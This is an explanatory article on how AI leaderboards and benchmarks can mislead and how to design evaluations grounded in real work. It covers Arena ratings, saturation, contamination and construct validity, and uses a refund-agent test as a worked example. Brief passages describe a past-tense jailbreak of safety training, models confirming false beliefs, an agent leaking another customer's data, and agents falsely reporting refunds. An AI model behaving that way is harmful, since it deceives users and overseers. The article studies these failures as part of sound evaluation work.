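# Designing AI evaluations around real-world performance and safety instead of leaderboard scores

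## How AI leaderboards work and where their scores mislead

AI evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Most public comparisons between models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Companies quote leaderboards when they launch a model, and customers consult them when they choose one. Leaderboard scores can mislead because of how they are produced, so researchers, independent testers and governments are now designing evaluations that use realistic work, measure reliability and harm as well as success, and compare test results with what happens once people use the model.

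### From tasks to a score

A benchmark begins with a task set. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or faults in a piece of software that the model has to repair. A harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records what it does, runs the model through the set. A grader then decides whether each output is good. The grader can be a program that compares the output with an answer key, a human expert, or another AI model. If there are *n* tasks, and the grade *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is the average:

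$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

A leaderboard ranks models by score, but the score depends on every choice made in testing as well as on the model. Changing only the harness, the software that runs the model through the test, can change the score substantially. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It tests agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps to complete a task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results under two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% under the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its best score was 99.9% under the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, as OpenAI designed the model to work. The score also varied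 with the amount of reasoning, and at the "low" setting the model scored 17.5% under the standard harness.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted the 99.9%. That figure is legitimate, and arguably the more useful one to customers who will run the model in OpenAI's own software, but it is a poor basis for comparing Astra with a rival tested under the standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels the conditions for each.

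Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, on 48 research-level mathematics problems. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded gives eight (17%). Evaluators call this measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Scores on a leaderboard aren't comparable if some are based on a single attempt and others on the best of several.

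### From votes to a rating

Some leaderboards score models by users' votes instead of an answer key. Arena launched in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A user types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The platform's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), came with a dataset of 100,000 such votes. By May 2025, LMArena had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models.

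Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that also serves in sports. Each model *i* has a positive strength π, and the chance that it beats model *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}, \qquad \beta = \ln \pi$$

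The second form shows that only the difference between two strengths matters. *SciArena* (2025), a paper on a similar voting platform for scientific questions, describes the fitting as a logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row with +1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for all the others. The regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes.

Arena rescales the strengths to resemble chess ratings, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gap of 100 points means that the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the time, and a gap of 20 points about 53%. Ranks can therefore exaggerate small differences. In the sample output for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, the second-placed model has a rating of 1098 and a 95% confidence interval from 1082 to 1114. That interval overlaps with those of the models in third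 to sixth place.

A vote also records only which of two answers a user preferred on reading them. Voters tend to favour long, neatly formatted replies even when these are no more accurate, as the chatbot vendor Botnation explains. Arena can correct for this by adding further features to the regression, which it calls style control. This adjusts for an answer's appearance, but not for whether the code ran or the advice was sound, which the voter may never have checked.

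### Saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4, the set of problems on which GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, was supposed to stay hard for years. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to a report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI carried by Sina, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, meaning that top models score so high that the test no longer separates them.

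The rise in scores reflects real progress in mathematics. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, which gives reason to suspect its models' scores. But Epoch AI kept the other 20 hidden from developers and the public as a held-out test, and five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved came from those 20. A saturated benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models, because two models that both score 98% may differ greatly on harder problems.

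The same thing happened more slowly to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. From 2024 on, leading models all scored between 88% and 93%, close enough that chance could explain their order.

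On some scales, saturation makes scores more uncertain instead of pushing them up against a maximum. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks in early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

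The usual response to a saturated test is a harder one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AIs scored 0%. The new test cannot rank those four against each other, which is the same problem a saturated test has.

### Contamination and tuning to the test

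Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. It can let the model recall answers it could not have worked out, and most developers neither track nor disclose it, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

In OpenAI's own cybersecurity results, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in existing software. OpenAI acknowledged that exposure to past flaws could have affected such results and built new tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the Italian site noze, points out that the model scored 39% on the version without historical flaws. Memory of published flaws may explain much of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and two scores from one model aren't enough to separate these explanations.

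A developer can also raise its model's score on a test without seeing any of its questions, by training on similar material. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried this by training three versions of a small language model that differed only in the share of Arena conversations in their training data. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users.

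| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled while MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rightly objects that ArenaHard is a static benchmark graded by an AI model, so the result does not show a gain among Arena's human voters. MMLU is also a narrow check on general ability, because it tests factual knowledge, which practice at conversation would hardly improve. Still, the experiment shows that a model can gain a lot on one kind of request without gaining elsewhere.

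Live voting offers limited protection here because users repeat requests. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Arena also shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with the companies testing them, to help those companies improve their models.

### Selective submission

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, best known for its findings on private testing, examined about 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that between January and March 2025, Meta privately tested 27 variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Arena published scores only for the models that companies went on to release. After testing its 27 variants, Meta made a single model public, which ranked second.

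The statistical problem is simple. Every rating contains some luck, because it rests on a finite number of votes. If a company tests *N* variants and publishes the best, the expected value of the published rating is higher than that of a single honest submission:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

This holds even if all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated it by submitting two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

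LMArena replied that the difference between the identical copies' ratings was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. This is true but does not answer the criticism, since a company that picks the best of many results is exploiting that noise.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. One passage of *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants, and another at about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected that the larger figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The figures may differ so much because the gain depends on how widely the variants' ratings vary. By a rough calculation that assumes ratings follow a bell curve, the best of ten variants lands about 1.5 standard deviations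 above the average, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. The identical copies had intervals of about ±20 points, which implies a standard error near 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high, enough to pass several models in a crowded part of the ranking.

LMArena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck. Real differences between variants remain, and LMArena considers finding the best variant a good use of the platform. Whether it is depends on how readers interpret the rating, because a company with 27 attempts can choose the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the one that works best for a hospital or a bank.

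Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since some of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it. LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It promised to label some scores as provisional. Under its April 2026 rules, companies may still test several variants privately, and the score of a model tested this way is marked as preliminary until enough votes have come in after release. Only the company sees the results for variants it abandons. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained in 2025 that this hides useful evidence about how well companies are doing, which is still true under the new rules.

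Removing models can distort ratings too. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all comparisons come from similar conditions, but Arena's users ask for different things over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of requests changed, and removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. They also counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing to users, compared with 47 that it listed as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

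### Averages that hide failures

An average score counts every failure equally. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 office tasks. On the remaining ten, one stops and asks for help, while the other deletes files. They get the same score, though an employer would prefer the first.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Average scores can also hide which people a model serves poorly. In another study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

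Merging many benchmarks into one index can hide how models differ on particular kinds of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index. Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167. A software team that chose a model by overall score would have picked the weaker one for its work.

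### The case for leaderboards

Despite these faults, benchmarks have done a great deal for the field. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as a critic who considers benchmarks broken but fixable and has studied why they drove progress anyway. The article gives two examples of their influence. In 1987, a speech recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the AI systems of the day could not beat plain statistical methods, which helped bring on a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network clearly won on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, and set off the boom in deep learning.

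Benchmarks are also cheap compared with the alternatives. The tasks and the grader already exist, so the main expense of testing another model is computing. That can still reach $26,000, as it did in Astra's best standard run on ARC-AGI-3, but evaluators don't have to recruit participants or wait months for results.

Comparability matters even more. A benchmark fixes the list of problems, the budget and the harness in advance, and its results include failures. AI companies have recently announced solutions to several open mathematical problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that such announcements reveal little about a model's success rate. Companies leave out failures and often do not disclose the cost or the amount of human help. Public data also makes benchmarks easier to scrutinise. Singh and colleagues could criticise Arena in such detail partly because Arena had released votes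 and code.

The best-known test of whether benchmark results hold up on new data is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test with new photographs, using the same source and selection procedure, and ran a decade's worth of models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They concluded that the fall did not come from researchers tuning their models to the old test, although people sometimes cite it as proof of such tuning.

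Their reasoning starts by splitting the fall into three parts. One is the effect of tuning to the old test, another is a difference in difficulty between the two sets of images, and the third is random sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error could account for only about one point. If tuning were to blame, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because they came out of more rounds of adjustment on the same images. They lost slightly less. The results lay close to a straight line:

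$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Each point gained on the old test brought a little more than a point on the new one, and the order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues almost recovered the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest new images, which suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were harder.

This is good evidence that a benchmark can rank models correctly while its absolute scores mislead, but it has limits. The order held across models whose original accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%, but it changed near the top, where the first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, with practically equal scores. The new images also came from the same source as the old ones, so performance on them is weak evidence of performance in a different setting. The study also doesn't rule out contamination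 in language models, whose training data may contain the test itself.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and in real conditions, where they often do worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and the real tasks they can do reliably. The finding rests on many separate studies with different tasks and models, so there is no single figure for the gap. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026 and mostly describes the models of 2025, so some of the weaknesses it lists may have shrunk since.

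It attributes the gap partly to poor construct validity, meaning that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are said to measure. For instance, a model can use a shortcut to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Benchmark results also leave out the users and the setting in which they use the model. In one study, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

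Evaluations can also miss problems that no one thought to test for. People use general-purpose models in more ways than any evaluator can list before release, and even small changes in wording can matter. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

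## Deciding what an evaluation has to show

An evaluation can narrow the gap between test scores and real-world performance only if its designers decide in advance what the results should show. For example, a shop that says an agent "can handle customer refunds" might mean that the agent pays the right amount to the right person, or only that customers are satisfied. An agent that paid every claim in full would satisfy customers but lose the shop money.

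Before writing any tasks, designers have to settle the claim they want to test, the decision that depends on it, the tasks it covers, the conditions of use, and the result that would count as failure. Suppose an online shop is deciding whether to let an agent pay refunds of up to £100 without staff approval. A quiz on the shop's returns policy would be little help, because an agent can answer the questions correctly and still refund the wrong order.

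### From a claim to a definition

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers study traits they cannot observe directly, such as openness to experience. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) divide measurement into four levels in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. For the shop, the background concept is "handling refunds", the systematized concept is a written definition of what that involves, the instrument is the set of tasks with its grader, and the measurements are the results on individual cases. They observe that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether the tasks cover the whole ability.

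The definition of success has to include local rules. Under the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service, an agent may offer $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight only if the customer asks and belongs to an eligible group. An agent that offers the money without being asked fails, though a more generous airline might want its agents to do so.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a way to reach such definitions. Evaluators study the existing workflow and interview the people who will use the system, be accountable for it or be affected by it. They turn these people's concerns into defined properties, then identify which they can judge from the system's outputs and which they can only observe in use. In the paper's example, a rail operator is considering software that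 ranks job applicants. The question "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" becomes one about productivity, and a worry that staff will lose skills becomes one about over-reliance. The example illustrates the method but isn't evidence that evaluations designed this way lead to better decisions.

An evaluation result may not hold under different conditions of use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which discusses bodies that would check AI tools, recommends tying each finding to a defined service and model version. An update calls for a new review, and a result from one customer base or jurisdiction does not automatically hold in another.

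### What developers, buyers and regulators need

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations for different purposes have conflicting priorities. Developers want quick results and detailed diagnoses, while people choosing between products want standardised comparisons. Operators and regulators need to know about rare but serious failures.

A developer might claim that the new version of a refund agent beats the old one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to build tests of new abilities from tasks the agent still struggles with, so that there is room to improve. A score of 30% on such a test is little guide to how the agent would handle a shop's ordinary customers, because the developer chose the tasks for being hard. The buyer's claim is that the agent does at least as well as the present arrangement, at an acceptable cost,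 when it works in the shop's systems and under its policy.

A regulator wants to know whether the business obeys the law. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) holds businesses responsible for what their agents do, even when another company supplies the agents, and warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Its refund example tells businesses to account for customers' legal rights over faulty goods and changes of mind, as well as any more generous terms in the contract. The guidance also advises having an experienced person review the agent's exchanges regularly, but it sets no pass mark. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that regulators generally explain why they require evaluation but leave the method largely to industry.

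These claims can conflict within a single task. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), an operator instructs its agent never to tell customers that a refund was denied, but to say that the finance department has the request, even though nobody has sent it there. The benchmark marks the obedient reply as wrong, while a test of instruction-following alone would mark it as right.

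### Common faults in 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of construct validity in language model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by a language model cut that to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each paper defined what its benchmark measured, selected tasks, scored answers and justified its claims.

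Almost every paper had at least one weakness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers' eight recommendations apply to the refund test as follows.

| Recommendation | What the review found | In a refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested | List what handling a refund involves and score each part |
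| Measure only that phenomenon | 21.1% required a structured answer format, which can be a difficulty in itself | Don't fail a correct refund over the layout of a date |
| Use representative tasks | 27.0% used data that was conveniently available | Sample the shop's own requests |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 38.2% reused earlier benchmarks or human exams | Report known faults in any borrowed cases |
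| Prepare for contamination | No overall figure | Keep some cases private |
| Compare models statistically | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | Give a margin of error |
| Analyse the errors | No overall figure | Separate wrong rules from wrong customers and broken tools |
| Justify construct validity | 53.4% offered evidence for it | Explain why a pass should mean good service in this shop |

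Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They consider the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. GSM8K scores are weaker evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

The percentages describe academic benchmarks up to 2024 and leave out those that companies released without peer review. Many rest on one expert's judgement of each paper. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance). A benchmark with a fault may still rank models correctly, as the stable order of models on ImageNet suggests.

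### Separating an ability from model size

Larger models do better at almost everything, so their scores on unrelated tests tend to rise together. A high score on a test of handling refunds might therefore show only that the model is large. Psychologists check for this problem by testing whether scores correlate strongly across tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less across tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If refund scores correlate as strongly with scores on history quizzes as with scores on other customer service tests, there is little reason to think that handling refunds is a separate ability.

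Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, builds model size into the statistics. The usual method, factor analysis, looks for a few hidden abilities that explain many scores. Kearns lets size affect the abilities and lets the abilities affect the scores:

$$f_{jk} = w_k \log n_j + u_{jk}, \qquad x_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{ik} f_{jk} + e_{ij}$$

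Here *n* is the number of parameters in model *j*, which are the numbers adjusted during training. *f* is the model's level of ability *k*, and *u* is the part of that ability that size does not explain. *x* is the model's score on test *i*, λ is how strongly that test depends on the ability, and *e* is error, such as the effect of a confusingly worded question. Kearns first transforms the scores to account for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that accuracy follows as models grow.

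The data covered 4,395 open models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tests shared and rose with model size. Kearns's model instead gave three sizeable factors, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size, though earlier researchers had taken it for a general ability.

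The results don't fully support that conclusion. A version with the transformed scores but no term for size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size gave a better balance between fit and simplicity, though. Kearns also hid each set of puzzles in turn and predicted the top fifth of its scores from the rest. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The thesis gives good reason to check whether a benchmark mainly tracks size, but its method can't yet show that a benchmark measures what it should. The method also needs parameter counts, which companies rarely publish for their leading models.

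### A specification for the refund agent

The shop can now replace "this agent can handle customer refunds" with a claim it can test: "The agent settles written refund requests of up to £100 from UK customers, in line with shop policy and consumer law, and passes other requests to staff. It runs on a named model version and is connected to the shop's order and payment systems." To handle these requests, the agent must identify the customer and the order, apply the right rule, pay the right amount, tell the customer the truth and recognise the limits of its authority.

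The task population is every written request of this kind that the shop receives. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a task that is a good model for the ordinary cases. A customer wants returns, an exchange and refunds on five items from one order, and the agent succeeds only if it authorises exactly the eligible items, refunds the correct amounts and replies. One variant extends the return window from 30 to 45 days, which makes another item refundable. In a second variant, the first refund comes back as "processing", and the agent has to check whether it went through.

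A random sample would contain few of the rare cases that do the most damage, so these need their own test set. The Era by Eon benchmark includes two customers with similar accounts, and a customer who falsely claims that staff have already agreed to a full refund. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) records an agent that let a user switch identity mid-conversation and then disclosed another customer's order.

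The grader should check the shop's records as well as the conversation, since an agent can say it made a refund when it didn't. The pass marks below are examples, and a real shop would set its own based on how much harm each kind of failure does.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Correct outcome in the shop's records | At least 95% of ordinary cases, and no worse than staff on the same cases |
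| Serious error: paying the wrong person, disclosing private data, denying a legal right or making a false promise | None in 300 ordinary cases, and none in the set of rare cases |
| Needless transfer to staff | At most 10% of ordinary cases |

If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. But a shop with 10,000 requests a month could still face almost 100 serious errors each month. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no serious errors.

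The test also needs to be tested. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some tasks asked for impossible things, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted doing nothing as a correct refusal. Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity, meaning that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability in question, from outcome validity, meaning that the grade correctly shows whether it succeeded. When a refund should be refused, the refund test should require the agent to tell the customer so and give the correct reason.

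The specification leaves out phone calls, larger refunds and the laws of other countries. It also doesn't cover whether staff will lose skills or whether fraudsters will learn to exploit the agent. The test may use software to play the customers, but *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. The shop won't know whether a pass predicts good service, which is called predictive validity, until it compares its test results with results in use.

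### Requirements for a replacement

A credible replacement for static leaderboards would have to meet these requirements:

- State the claim, the decision, the model version and the conditions of use, and say which changes call for a new test.
- Define the population of tasks and sample from it, with a separate set for rare but costly cases.
- Check that a known good solution passes every task, that an agent which does nothing fails, and that two experts would reach the same verdict.
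- Fix the pass marks in advance, report serious errors separately from successes, and give the uncertainty of both.
- Keep some tasks hidden from developers.
- Publish the test settings and the result on each task where privacy and security allow. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without such detail it is hard to check what a score means.
- Compare the results with what happens in use, and list what the test leaves out.

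### Whether purpose-built tests can be compared

One objection is that if every organization writes its own test, nobody can compare the results. A leaderboard at least gives every model the same questions.

The scores people compare often come from tests run under different conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the model and benchmark measures they covered lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. More than one organisation had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these (51.9%). That sample is small, and the 5% threshold ignores chance variation, but the differences show that scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable.

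*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on deliberate attacks against AI models, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Suppose two shops use AI agents to handle returns, and one accepts returns for 30 days and the other for 45. A single answer key would mark correct decisions at one of them as errors. Each shop could instead measure the share of requests that its agent settles correctly under its own policy, with both shops using the same definition of a serious error. They could also test both agents on the same small set of cases to see whether a difference in scores comes from the agents or from harder customers.

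A buyer choosing between three agents has a simpler task, because the buyer can run the same test on all three in the same systems. The purchase depends on this comparison, and a purpose-built test provides it better than a public ranking does.

Scores from businesses' own tests cannot be used to compare agents across the whole market. If one agent scores 94% on one shop's test and another scores 91% on a different shop's test, the scores do not show which agent is better. A small business may also not be able to afford its own test. Fixed public benchmarks remain useful for drawing up a shortlist and following general progress.

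## Taking tasks from real work and grading them

A purpose-built test needs tasks and a grader, and both are harder to take from real work than from an exam. An exam question comes with an answer key, but a floor plan or a legal memo can be good in many ways, and its faults may be noticeable only to a practitioner. Even so, since 2025 several groups have built large benchmarks, such as OpenAI's GDPval, from the work people do for a living.

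### How OpenAI built GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), rather than with a list of abilities. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. To identify these, they had GPT-4o label every task listed for an occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with frequent and important tasks counting for more. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

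People from these occupations wrote the tasks. They had at least four years of experience, 14 on average, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task has a request and a deliverable, the finished work the expert produced. About two-thirds also come with reference files. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model receives a price list and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and return a spreadsheet.

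Each task then went through at least three reviews by other experts, and five on average, with revisions in between. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and sometimes several weeks. The reviews did not remove every fault. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark of healthcare and finance work, GDPval's expert graders rated 89% of the published tasks as well specified.

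To grade a model's work, an expert from the same occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks them. Evaluators call this a blinded pairwise comparison, because the expert does not know which deliverable came from a person. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work wins or ties:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{wins} + \text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

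Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each published task, and three experts graded each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model this way could take about 2,000 hours of expert work.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first GDPval results, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. It stood out for layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy. By February 2026 the top score had risen to 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), which Brand and Burnham attribute to GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's September 2026 results table for GPT-6 Astra omits GDPval, and the February figure probably understates what the newest models can do.

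### What a win is worth

A win rate does not show how much time a model would save, because someone has to check its work. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what would happen if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the result, and did the task from scratch whenever the result wasn't good enough. The expected time is

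$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time an expert needs to do the task alone, and *w* the model's win rate. For GPT-5, *M* is about 4.5 minutes, *R* is 109 minutes and *w* is 39%, so *T* comes to about 360 minutes. The expert finishes only 1.12 times faster than without the model.

By the same formula, a model saves time only if its win rate is above (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the experts down. If review still took 109 minutes, a model with a 74% win rate would cut the average time to about 220 minutes.

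The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every bad deliverable and that the only harm from a bad one is the time spent redoing it. A win rate also counts all losses equally, however severe they are. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were worse, including roughly 3% for catastrophic work, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

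### What GDPval leaves out

Each GDPval request explains what to do and where to find the data, and the model gets one attempt and can't ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detail in the requests helps by cutting them to 42% of their length, removing information such as where to look in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The benchmark also excludes physical work, proprietary software, personal data and anything that requires talking to other people.

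Some tasks get easier over time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the published tasks assume a date that has passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now write with hindsight.

The human baseline is also becoming outdated, because many professionals now use AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared the open model GLM 5.2 with experts working alone and with experts using AI on the 220 published tasks. The experts using AI took about 23% less time, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the work of unaided experts. An AI model did the grading, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a score against unaided experts is weak evidence of whether a model can replace someone who already uses AI.

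### Paid freelance projects

Experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test, whereas the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that clients had already paid for. It is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the organisers collected 550 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240. Half of these took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raise the average to 29 hours. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings and music arrangements.

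Three people compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Scale Labs reported 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra that October, a gap of one project in 240. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% in November.

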